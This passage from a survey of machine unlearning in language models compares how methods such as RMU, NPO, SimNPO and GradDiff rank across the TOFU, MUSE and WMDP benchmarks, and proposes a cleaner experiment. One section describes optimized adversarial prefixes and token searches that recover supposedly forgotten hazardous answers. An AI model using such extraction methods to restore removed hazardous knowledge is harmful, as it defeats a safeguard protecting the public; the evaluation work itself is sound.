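| Original model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Filter | 31.7 | 54.1 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 |

RMU lowers the overall MMLU score by one point, but it lowers virology to chance and computer security by 20 points. SSD lowers the overall score far more, yet it scores higher than RMU on both subjects. SSD therefore ranks below RMU on general knowledge but above it on knowledge close to the forget set. Part of SSD's advantage there probably comes from forgetting much less. The filter removes about as much hazardous biology knowledge as RMU. It scores three points lower than RMU on MMLU and more than 23 points higher on virology, though it had the advantage of being trained on questions from the same pools as the test.

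A single term from the forgotten topic can lower RMU's accuracy on ordinary questions. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each of a set of MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the right answer in place. The original model's accuracy generally rose, but RMU's fell by 28%, almost to the level of guessing.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a longer list of terms and more methods. With the subject, model and training recipe unchanged, one irrelevant answer option lowered RMU's accuracy from 61.0%, the highest of the five methods they report, to 49.7%, the lowest. Gradient ascent, NPO, NPO + KLR and SCRUB all ended between 56.8% and 60.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods had already made the inserted terms improbable, which would make the false option easier to rule out.

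Overlap between forgotten and retained material also hurts methods that learn to refuse. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model makes up an answer to the first and gets the second right. Preference training towards refusals tends to make the model decline both, as does ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions and corrupts the model's input when they appear. Both methods score well when the retained question is asked alone but much worse when it is part of a pair. Gradient ascent scores lower on the question alone, but pairing barely changes its score.

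Figures from Hu and colleagues show the same pattern when gradient ascent is compared with other methods. On retained TOFU questions, gradient ascent scores 32.3 when the question is asked alone and 30.8 when it is asked in a pair. NPO falls from 52.3 to 29.9 and SCRUB from 48.4 to 27.7, so gradient ascent rises from last to third of five. Kendall's tau between the orders with and without pairing is 0.6 on TOFU and WMDP, 0.4 on Harry Potter and 1 on famous people. The top method changes only on Harry Potter, where less than a point separates the top three on paired questions.

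Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on paired questions, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once. Gradient ascent's stability is also less impressive than it looks, because its answers to retained questions were poor from the start.

The retain set used in training can strengthen or weaken such effects. *Hubble* first used Wikipedia text as the retain set, then repeated the tests with the items to keep, which are near neighbours of the items to forget. The general pattern stayed the same. Even when trained on these neighbours, RMU and RR, which disturb the model's representations, performed worse than SatImp.

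The order also depends on the text a model is trained on after unlearning. Hu and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on harmless text and measured how much the forgotten answers came back. On WMDP, text related to the forgotten topic raised gradient ascent's overlap with the original answers from 12 to 31, while meaningless filler text raised it only to 15. SCRUB had forgotten less, with an overlap of 21, but related text raised it only to 28, which reversed the order of the two methods.

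*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning on documents that share content. Its five documents describe invented professors in different styles, such as an interview or a ranked list. Each document covers 60 professors who appear in all five and 12 who appear nowhere else. A model that unlearns one document should lose its wording and the 12 unique profiles but keep the 60 shared ones. Most of the nine methods tested can remove the wording, but they often cannot remove the unique facts without damaging the shared ones. A method's success at preventing copying is therefore a poor guide to its success at removing facts selectively.

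The DUSK researchers decided in advance which facts should stay. Other benchmarks are less clear about this. WMDP counts virology among the subjects to keep, although much of it is close to what the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues point out that if a retained question depends on the forgotten data, effective unlearning should lower the score on it. RMU's collapse on virology could then count partly as success, and RMU's rank would depend on how much of virology a developer wanted to remove.

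## How much of a reversal comes from the way each task is scored?

Changing the scoring rule can nearly reverse a ranking of unlearning methods, even when the data and the unlearned models stay the same. Privacy, copyright and hazardous-knowledge benchmarks use different scoring rules because they measure different things, so part of any reversal between two of them may come from the rules.

Suppose $k$ measures how much of the forget set a model still shows, and $k^*$ is the level to aim for, such as the retrained model's. A privacy test penalizes a miss in either direction, because a model that is abnormally ignorant of some data reveals that someone removed it. A hazard test penalizes only knowledge above the target, which is usually chance:

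$$\text{privacy penalty}=|k-k^*|,\qquad \text{hazard penalty}=\max(k-k^*,\,0).$$

Suppose $k^*=0.3$, and one method brings $k$ down to 0 while another stops at 0.4. Their privacy penalties are 0.3 and 0.1, so the gentler method ranks higher. Their hazard penalties are 0 and 0.1, so the harsher method ranks higher, although neither model has changed. Copyright tests are usually one-sided too, but their $k$ is how much of the protected text the model reproduces. MUSE combines one-sided scores with a two-sided score, PrivLeak.

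### Author profiles with and without the privacy test

The TOFU ranking by Dorna and colleagues shows how much a two-sided test can matter. SimNPO ranks first and GradDiff last when the overall score includes membership inference, the privacy measure. When the score combines only forgetting and utility, GradDiff ranks first with 0.87 and SimNPO drops to sixth of eight.

The cause is the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. GradDiff scores 0.97 on forgetting, 0.79 on utility and only 0.0033 on privacy, so its overall score is

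$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.0033}+\frac{1}{0.79}}\approx\frac{3}{1.0+306+1.3}\approx 0.01.$$

The privacy term makes up more than 99% of the denominator, so even perfect forgetting and utility would barely raise the score. Without that term, the score is $2/(1.03+1.27)\approx0.87$. SimNPO scores lowest on forgetting, at 0.32, and leaving out its privacy score of 0.63 lowers its overall score from 0.53 to 0.49.

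The last column below shows the ordinary average of the same three scores.

| Method | Harmonic mean with privacy | Harmonic mean without privacy | Ordinary average with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
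| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Kendall's tau between the first two columns is −0.46, lower than for any pair of tasks compared so far. The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. With an ordinary average, SimNPO stays first but GradDiff rises from last to second, because a privacy score near zero then lowers its average by at most a third of a point.

Leaving privacy out of the score also lowers the rank of the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors and is what unlearning is supposed to imitate. It scores 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.47. (The published table prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the ranking with privacy.) Six of the eight methods score higher than that. This ranking may be acceptable for removing hazardous knowledge, but it makes little sense for a privacy request.

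SimNPO leads RMU on author profiles but trails it on hazards. Without the privacy test, RMU leads on author profiles too, by 0.53 to 0.49. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used roughly the same scoring rule, a harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, on hazardous cybersecurity, and RMU again led by about 0.04. SimNPO's lead on author profiles therefore depends on the privacy test, which rewards closeness to the retrained model. No hazard benchmark does this.

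For NPO and RMU the effect is the opposite. When the score includes privacy, RMU is far ahead of NPO on author profiles, as it is on hazards in most studies. When the score leaves privacy out, NPO leads on author profiles by 0.69 to 0.53, so the two methods change rank between the tasks. Scoring both tasks by a similar rule can therefore create a reversal as well as remove one.

The privacy scores that have so much influence are also among the less stable measurements. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts to forget and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. The four membership inference tests separated them well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93. They then compressed unlearned models to four bits per weight, which cannot add knowledge to a model. On a scale where 1 means that no forgotten knowledge seems to return, the four tests scored only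 0.48 to 0.61, while extraction strength, the reconstruction measure from the MUSE reruns, scored 0.95.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger objection, that membership inference is unsuitable for language models because it typically requires training many extra "shadow" models. That objection does not apply to the four tests here, which use the tested model's own probabilities. But scoring them requires a retrained model and similar text that the model was not trained on, and a developer may have neither.

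### Copying text and knowing what it says

Results on MUSE News differ greatly depending on whether the test measures recall of the articles' wording or their content. Shkabrii and colleagues scored the same runs both ways. On questions about the forgotten articles, the model loses at least a third of its utility under every method before it answers as poorly as the retrained model. On word-for-word reproduction, PINT matches the retrained model with 91% of utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

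The paper ranks all seven of its methods by the questions but gives reproduction figures for only these three, and those figures alone don't show that any two methods change places. But the choice of measure does determine whether the task looks solvable. A newspaper that only wants the model to stop copying its articles could use PINT, and perhaps gradient ascent. If it also wants the model to lose the content of the articles, it would have to accept a badly damaged model.

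Copying is probably easier to stop than one-word answers because it requires a long run of correct predictions. A model that picks the right next word 98% of the time reproduces 50 words without an error about 36% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it does so about 0.5% of the time. MUSE gives credit for partial overlap, so real scores fall less steeply, but a small loss of accuracy still lowers the score for reciting a passage much more than the score for a one-word answer.

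The utility test adds to the difference. On News, it uses 100 questions about other BBC articles, scored the same way as the 100 questions about the forgotten articles. A method that makes the model worse at answering questions in general therefore improves its forgetting score but lowers its utility score. The two scores are less closely tied when the forgetting score measures how much of the text the model reproduces.

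The MUSE comparisons by Lee and colleagues (2024) and by Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let us compare the effect of the measure with the effect of the data. Each reports two measures, copying and knowledge, on two corpora, News and Books, so we can vary one while holding the other fixed. The table gives Kendall's tau for each case, using the same six methods per study as before and counting lower scores as better.

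| Study | News against Books, by copying | News against Books, by knowledge | Copying against knowledge, on News | Copying against knowledge, on Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Tau averages 0.35 when the corpus changes and 0.57 when the measure changes. Changing the measure therefore reorders the methods somewhat less than changing the corpus does, but each average comes from only four values, with six methods per study, which is too few to be sure of the difference. In the 2024 results on News, most of the disagreement between measures comes from NPO + GDR, which copies the least of the six methods but ranks fifth on knowledge.

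Even a change of wording can matter. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) measured extraction strength on TOFU twice, with the original answers and with paraphrases of them. To make the methods comparable, they mixed each unlearned model's weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_0$,

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

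and chose the largest $\alpha$ that kept most of the original score on retained material. The methods then differ mainly in how much they forget.

The table shows the results for forgetting 20 authors, where lower is better.

| Method | Phi-1.5: original wording | Phi-1.5: paraphrase | Llama-2-7B: original wording | Llama-2-7B: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
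| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GradDiff | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

On Phi-1.5, gradient ascent ranks first on the original wording and fifth on paraphrases, while GradDiff goes from fourth to first. Tau between the two rankings is 0.07. Wang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent overfits to the exact sentences. But on Llama-2-7B, the top four are the same on both versions, and tau is 0.87. Phi-1.5 could complete little of the paraphrased text even before unlearning, so its ranking depends on small differences.

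Mixing the weights also changes how gradient ascent compares with NPO. In the paper's main illustration, before mixing, gradient ascent removes more and NPO retains more, so neither is clearly better. Once mixing brings both models to about the same retention, NPO removes more.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

Most hazard benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, although someone seeking dangerous knowledge would want a written explanation. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared RMU and NPO on WMDP when the model had to answer in three ways:

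- **Choose:** the correct letter must be more likely than the other three letters.
- **Name an option:** the correct letter must be the likeliest next token in the model's entire vocabulary.
- **Generate:** the model must write out the text of the correct answer.

The researchers took the first 100 questions in each of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For each question, they searched for the shortest string of extra tokens that would make the model give the right answer. They counted the search as a success if the string was shorter than a fixed limit, so a lower success rate means better forgetting.

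When the model only has to choose, RMU and NPO both reduce the success rate slightly. When it has to name an option, both reduce it a lot, RMU by a little more. When it has to generate text, RMU lowers the success rate but NPO raises it above the original model's, which makes NPO look worse than no unlearning.

Part of the gap between choosing and naming probably arises because NPO makes meaningless tokens more likely than any of the four letters. The correct letter can then still be more likely than the other three, but it is no longer the most likely token overall.

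NPO does better on generated text under a second measure from the same search, which divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A high ratio means that the answer is easy to extract. On biology, the median ratio is 2.5 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so NPO makes the answers harder to extract, but less so than RMU. How far NPO is behind RMU, and whether it helps at all, therefore depends on the format and the measure, but NPO does not clearly beat RMU in any of these tests.

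Letter scores are also easy to distort. Feng and colleagues tested an adversarial prefix, a string of tokens optimized to bring back forgotten answers, on WMDP biology. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the model's most likely answer letter, but 26.3% when they scored what it wrote. The gap is hard to interpret exactly, because guessing gives 25% only when the model has options to choose from. Still, a researcher would conclude from the letters that most of the knowledge had survived, but would see much less of it in the written answers.

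The order of the answer options can matter as much. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), moving the correct answers from mostly A to D raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76.0 to 100, because the model had come to choose A more often. The higher score suggested that the model had forgotten everything, although only the position of the answers had changed. A ranking that includes such a model partly depends on where the test's designers put the correct answers.

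The format also affects tests of how long forgetting lasts. Feng and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on WMDP's retain data. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when scored by the answer's letter, but not when scored by the probability of the answer's text, particularly for NPO. The models also tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the unlearning data. In this experiment, NPO used multiple-choice questions for unlearning and RMU used whole papers, so a relearning test in only one format could favour either method.

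### The same facts in four formats

The format of the question can reverse a ranking even when the facts stay the same. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) had two models forget facts about 200 famous people and tested them with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and questions to be answered letter by letter. Answering letter by letter makes the model use different tokens from those used during unlearning.

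The study compares gradient ascent and NPO, which lower the likelihood of ordinary text, with refusal training and DPO, which use question-answer pairs to train the model to decline. Each cell gives the percentage fall in the probability of the correct answer, first on questions to forget and then on questions to retain. A good method has a high first number and a low second one. A negative number means the probability rose.

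| Model and method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, gradient ascent | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.4 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| Llama-3, NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Llama-3, refusal training | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.5 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |
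| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42.5 / 16.1 | 41.2 / 16.0 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 54.8 / 41.5 |
| Mistral, NPO | 53.1 / 27.4 | 55.2 / 31.6 | 3.5 / 0.8 | 79.5 / 71.6 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33.1 / 13.5 | 24.5 / 35.4 | 11.4 / 12.2 | −3.2 / −7.4 |
| Mistral, DPO | 36.2 / 15.8 | 38.1 / 29.1 | 10.8 / 11.0 | 51.4 / 45.4 |

When methods are ranked only by how much forgetting they cause, their order on plain questions is nearly the reverse of their order on multiple choice. On Llama-3, refusal training causes the most forgetting on plain questions, followed by DPO, NPO and gradient ascent. On multiple choice, the order is gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and DPO, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.67. Tau is also −0.67 on Mistral, but there NPO and gradient ascent cause the most forgetting on plain questions, and refusal training and DPO cause the most on multiple choice.

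Ye and colleagues attribute the dependence on format to the training data. Refusal methods learn to decline prompts that look like their training questions. Gradient ascent and NPO make particular words less likely, and the letter labels in multiple-choice questions were not among them. This explains the Llama-3 results well, but it does not explain why refusal methods lead on multiple choice with Mistral.

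Most of the disagreement disappears once we also count the damage to retained facts in the same format. On Llama-3, subtracting the second number in each cell from the first puts NPO first in all four formats, followed by gradient ascent, DPO and refusal training. On Mistral, gradient ascent leads NPO in three formats and trails it by less than a point in the fourth, with DPO third and refusal training last in all four. Subtraction is a crude rule, but it shows where the reversals came from. Refusal training led on Llama-3's plain questions largely because it made the model less likely to answer questions about anyone.

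Refusal training and DPO barely changed the models' scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model writes its answers. A hazard benchmark that measures utility only with MMLU would therefore understate how much refusal methods reduce utility.

A method that does not train on a single format may avoid much of the problem. Ye and colleagues' method, ROCR, changes a model's weights so that the model treats one concept as another, for instance Stephen King as Donald Trump. On Llama-3, ROCR makes the model forget more than the other four methods do in every format, and performance on retained facts drops by at most 7.8%.

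Testing a method on several formats may still not be enough if the questions all concern the forget set. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) applied seven measures to models unlearned with NPO or RMU, using both the forget set and other text close to it in meaning. Across three models and three datasets, no measure gave consistent results on the two kinds of text in every setting.

### When the difference in scoring should count

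The scores arguably differ because the tasks have different aims. A hospital that deletes a patient's record needs to hide that the record was ever in the training data, so it should rank GradDiff last on author profiles. A developer removing knowledge of dangerous viruses has no reason to care about membership inference and could reasonably prefer the ranking without it. They would be right to choose different methods from the same table. Reversals of this kind therefore matter to anyone choosing a method, even though they are weak evidence about whether biographies are harder to unlearn than biology.

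The same reply covers the difference between copying and knowledge, because a publisher may want to stop one without the other. It works much less well for differences in format. Feng and colleagues accept that sensitivity to format may be harmless where users prefer one format, but argue that unlearning should stop a model from producing the forgotten information in any form. A developer removing weapons knowledge does not want a model that picks the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question but can still write out the right answer, so a reversal that depends on the answer letters is a fault in the test.

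Some reversals remain even when both tasks use the same score. UNDIAL and WGA swap order on utility between MUSE Books and MUSE News. NPO and "I don't know" training swap order on leaks between real emails and invented authors, and GradDiff and IdkDPO do so between pretrained and fine-tuned facts on Llama-2. Different scoring cannot explain these cases, so their causes must lie in the data, the models or the settings.

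## Could tuning, model choice or chance explain the reversals?

Tuning, model choice and chance could explain many of the reversals, because researchers rarely change the task while keeping everything else the same. A typical paper runs each benchmark on a different language model, reuses some settings that suited another benchmark, and reports one score per method. If two methods then change rank, the cause may be the model, the settings or chance rather than the task.

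### Each benchmark has its own model

| Benchmark | Usual model | Other models that researchers have used |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-2-7B, Phi-1.5, larger Llama-3 models, Qwen2.5 |
| MUSE News | Llama-2-7B | Few |
| MUSE Books | ICLM-7B | OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B |

Recent work mostly keeps to these pairings. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both run TOFU on six Llama and Qwen models, MUSE on ICLM-7B and Llama-2-7B, and WMDP on Zephyr-7B. SimNPO's lead over RMU on author profiles was measured on a small Llama model, and RMU's lead on hazards mostly on Zephyr-7B, so the model changes along with the task.

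*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) seem to avoid the problem for news and books, since both report using Llama-2-7B for the two corpora. But the second paper starts from the checkpoints released with MUSE, which used ICLM-7B for Books, so it may have mislabeled its Books model.

Changing the model can change how methods rank even on the same task. Wang and colleagues ran six methods on TOFU with both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. When the methods are ranked by how much of the original wording the model can still reconstruct, Kendall's tau between the two models' rankings is 0.20 for forgetting 2 authors, 0.33 for 10 and 0.07 for 20. For 20 authors, the four methods that lower the likelihood of the forget set rank in the order gradient ascent, NPO, gradient ascent + KLR and GradDiff on Phi-1.5, and in exactly the reverse order on Llama-2-7B.

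The ranking changes less when the number of authors varies and the model stays fixed, with an average tau of 0.51. The comparison between models is imperfect because Wang and colleagues used twice the learning rate for Phi-1.5 and a different layer for RMU.

Yang and colleagues ran a broader check, testing seven methods on six models with the 20-author TOFU task. The methods include LUNAR, which steers the model's representations towards those it has when it can't answer a question, and BS-T, which suppresses both the forgotten token and its most likely alternatives. When the methods are ranked by a combined score for forgetting and retention, tau across the 15 pairs of models ranges from 0.43 to 0.90 and averages 0.66. BS-T ranks first on all six models, so only the other six methods change rank.

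When the same seven methods are ranked by utility on the other benchmarks, tau is 0.81 between Books and WMDP and 0.52 between News and each of those two, for an average of 0.62. Changing the benchmark and the model together therefore changes the ranking about as much as changing only the model does on TOFU. This comparison is rough because the TOFU score includes forgetting and the others do not. Five of the seven methods also score within 1.4 points of one another on MMLU, so their order on WMDP means little. Still, these results provide no evidence of a task effect beyond what changing the model alone could produce.

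### Settings from a method's home benchmark

RMU can perform worse outside the benchmark it was designed for because two of its settings depend heavily on the model: the layer whose representations it scrambles, and the steering strength $c$, which sets the length of the random target vector. The standard WMDP recipe alters parts of layers 5 to 7 in Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers. Layer 7 is about a fifth of the way through that model but almost halfway through Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. The same $c$ may also produce a target vector that is much longer than the normal representations in one layer and shorter than those in another.

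Wang and colleagues tried RMU at three depths, then mixed in some of the original weights to restore performance on retained material. The table shows the resulting extraction strength for forgetting two authors with $c=2$, where lower is better.

| Layer | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Shallow | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Deep | 0.52 | 0.28 |

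The shallow layer is best on Phi-1.5 and worst on Llama-2-7B. With the middle layer, RMU produces no forgetting on Phi-1.5 at any steering strength. The deep-layer result on Llama-2-7B comes with slightly lower retention, but at $c=7$ the deep layer is best for both forgetting and retention.

Steering strength can matter as much. When RMU is applied at the middle layer of Llama-2-7B to forget 20 authors, raising $c$ from 4 to 7 improves its score from 0.75 to 0.58 (lower is better) but slightly reduces retention. That would move RMU from last of six methods to fifth.

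NPO is just as sensitive to the weight of its retain term. Wang and colleagues started from the weight of 1 that its inventors suggested and settled on 20. When forgetting 10 authors on Llama-2-7B, this changed NPO's score from 0.61 to 0.11 and moved it from fifth place to second. Giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee an equally good search. Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 trials, but they tried no retain weight above 5 for NPO and tested RMU's steering strength only at 1, 10 and 100. Their retain term for NPO differs from Wang and colleagues', so 20 may not be the best weight there.

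Some papers retune only some of the methods for a new benchmark. On MUSE, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* keeps the method-specific TOFU settings for gradient ascent, GradDiff, DPO, RMU and UNDIAL but uses new settings for the other six methods. Any change in rank between the two groups could reflect this difference in tuning.

Yang and colleagues found that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. They used seven tuning runs per method on TOFU, then started from the best settings on WMDP and MUSE and needed five more runs on each. This still led to good settings faster than a search from scratch. The main results include only the retuned models, so we can't tell from them how many places in the ranking a method would lose with its old settings.

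It is hard to tell during training when a method has gone too far. Yang and colleagues found that the training loss keeps falling steadily while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then worsens. The turning point also depends on the model. With identical settings, Qwen models over-forget more than Llama models do.

A better search can change the ranking even when the methods stay the same. Yang and colleagues' EfficientSoup takes the original model and two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed, and searches for the best weighted average of their weights. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, it raises GradDiff's combined score from 5.6 to 7.8 out of 10, while BS-T, which already led, gains less than 0.1. Applying it to all seven methods moves GradDiff from last place to fourth. GradDiff had ranked low largely because its tuned runs forgot too much, which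 averaging with the original model can undo.

### How much chance could explain

Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders. If the rankings on two tasks are unrelated, each order on the second task is equally likely, so the probability of any value of tau is the fraction of the 720 orders that produce it.

| Discordant pairs (of 15) | Tau | Probability of a tau at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
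| 1 | 0.87 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 23.5% |

With six methods, tau must reach 0.73 to be good evidence, by the usual 5% standard, that two tasks rank the methods alike. With eight methods, 0.57 is enough. In the 2024 MUSE results, the agreement of 0.6 on utility between news and books falls just short of the six-method threshold. Showing that one task tends to reverse the other's order would take a tau of −0.73 with six methods, and none of the comparisons between tasks comes near that.

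A low tau is weak evidence of a real difference too, because random error in the scores can scramble two rankings that are truly the same. Suppose six methods have the same true order on two tasks, with equal steps between neighbours, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one step. On a single task, two neighbours appear in the wrong order with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.24,$$

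where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two tasks then disagree about that pair with probability $2p(1-p)\approx0.36$. Adding up all 15 pairs gives an expected tau of about 0.67, although no method is better suited to either task. A tau of 0.6 therefore fits both identical rankings with noisy scores and unrelated rankings that happen to agree.

To choose between these explanations, we need to know how much scores vary from run to run, which few papers report. Dorna and colleagues give a single score per method, so we can't tell whether SimNPO, which leads RMU by 0.01, would still lead in a second run.

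Wang and colleagues may have accidentally repeated an experiment. They tuned NPO in two stages, and both stages include the same combination of settings. The two sets of forgetting scores differ by 0.04 on average across the two models and three sizes of forget set, and by 0.11 at most. This gap could be random, or it could come from an unrecorded change in settings. If it is random, it matters for the ranking on Phi-1.5 with 20 authors, where the bottom four methods all score between 0.49 and 0.55.

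Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed affects results, but they tune it like any other setting, choosing the best of four values. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation better than the mean, so this choice favors methods whose scores vary more. They average three runs of their language-quality test, but this mostly reduces variation in the answers and in the AI judge's marks, not in the unlearning itself.

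*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) accounts for chance better. It tunes each method separately, repeats the whole procedure with five independent seeds, and plots forgetting against utility at several strengths for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Chance is unlikely to explain the largest reversals. UNDIAL keeps 0.16 more utility than WGA on Books but 0.27 less on News. Random errors would have to be large, and in opposite directions, to produce both gaps. A different base model or a badly chosen learning rate could produce them more easily. Dorna and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.0003 for UNDIAL, thirty times the rate that many MUSE comparisons use for every method.

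### An experiment that would isolate the task

A simple model of the scores shows what such an experiment has to measure. Let $y_{mts}$ be the score of method $m$ on task $t$ with seed $s$:

$$y_{mts}=\mu+a_m+b_t+g_{mt}+\varepsilon_{mts}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how good the method is in general, $b_t$ is how easy the task is, and $\varepsilon_{mts}$ is random error. A genuine reversal must come from $g_{mt}$, the extra advantage that a method has on a particular task. With only one seed, $g_{mt}$ is indistinguishable from $\varepsilon_{mts}$. If each task has its own model, $g_{mt}$ also includes any advantage the method has on that model.

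The experiment could start with one base model and three invented texts of equal length: a set of biographies, a novel, and a handbook for a made-up technical field that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Researchers would fine-tune the model until it recalled all three about equally well, then unlearn one text per run. For comparison, they would also retrain the model three times, leaving out a different text each time. Every test would use the same question formats and scoring. This design would not cover knowledge from pretraining, which WMDP tests. A second version could insert the texts during pretraining, as *Hubble* did with books and biographies.

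A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning runs on each task, over ranges wide enough to include settings that had worked elsewhere, and would choose among those runs by the same rule. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides a simple rule for WMDP, which is to discard any model that keeps less than 95% of its original utility and then take the one that forgets most. Running each task's best settings on the other two tasks would directly measure how much of a reversal comes from borrowed settings.

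The researchers would then repeat the chosen settings with at least five new seeds, report averages, and compare the methods' full forgetting-utility frontiers. Repeating everything on a second base model would show whether a method's advantage depends on the task or the model.

The experiment would need only modest computing time. Tuning six methods on three tasks, with 27 runs for each method on each task, takes 486 runs. Five seeds at five points on each frontier add 450, for a total of 936. Dorna and colleagues put the turnaround for their 1-billion-parameter TOFU model at 15 minutes, so all the runs would take about ten days on a single GPU, though longer texts would need more time. At 7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues spent 9.9 GPU-hours on six GradDiff runs on MUSE Books, including the tests. At that rate, 936 runs would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, or eight days on the eight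 GPUs they used.

Several published studies have some of these features.

| Study | What it does well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *LUME* | One model and three kinds of text | Only four related methods, all with the same settings |
| Zhu and colleagues | Novels and hazards on the same two models, with several settings per method | Only three methods, and only multiple-choice tests of forgetting |
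| *Hubble* | Books and biographies in one model's pretraining data, with tuned methods | Only three methods, and no hazardous knowledge |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven methods with the same number of tuning runs on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP | Models change with the benchmark, and the seed is a tuned setting |
| *Neuralyzing the Trace* | Separate tuning, five seeds and trade-off curves on three models | Trade-off curves for author profiles only |
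| Shkabrii and colleagues | Whole frontiers in eight settings | Models change with the benchmark |

Zhu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the task. They traced most of the disagreement in rankings between novels and hazardous knowledge to the style of the forget text, which is another reason to doubt that subject matter causes the reversals. But they compared only three methods, which is too few to settle the question.

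## Is any method best, or never beaten, on every task?

PINT, which makes a model's internal representations uninformative about the next token, is the strongest candidate for a method that is best on every task. It has the best average in the widest comparison so far, but falls more than 1% short of the best method in two of the eight settings.

Suppose each method gets one overall score per task. A method can be best on average without coming first on any task. For example, a method that scores 0.9 on each of six tasks averages 0.9, while six specialists that each score 1.0 on a different task and 0.7 on the other five average 0.75. Being best on every task is a stricter standard because it requires the highest score on each one. Pareto dominance on every task is stricter still, because the method must be at least as good as every rival on each criterion, such as forgetting, utility and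 privacy.

"Never beaten" is a weaker claim than "best" and means that no rival dominates the method. Beating it could require dominating it on just one task or on all the tasks taken together, which is much harder.

### How extra criteria protect weak methods

The more criteria there are, the less likely one method is to beat another on all of them. If two methods are equally likely to win each criterion, and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins all $k$ is $2^{1-k}$. That is 50% for two criteria, 6% for five and less than 1% for eight.

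The number of undominated methods therefore grows. Let $N_k(n)$ be the expected number among $n$ methods with unrelated scores on $k$ criteria. Sort the methods by one criterion. The method in place $i$ is undominated if none of those above it beats it on all the remaining criteria, which has probability $N_{k-1}(i)/i$. So

$$N_1(n)=1,\qquad N_k(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{N_{k-1}(i)}{i}.$$

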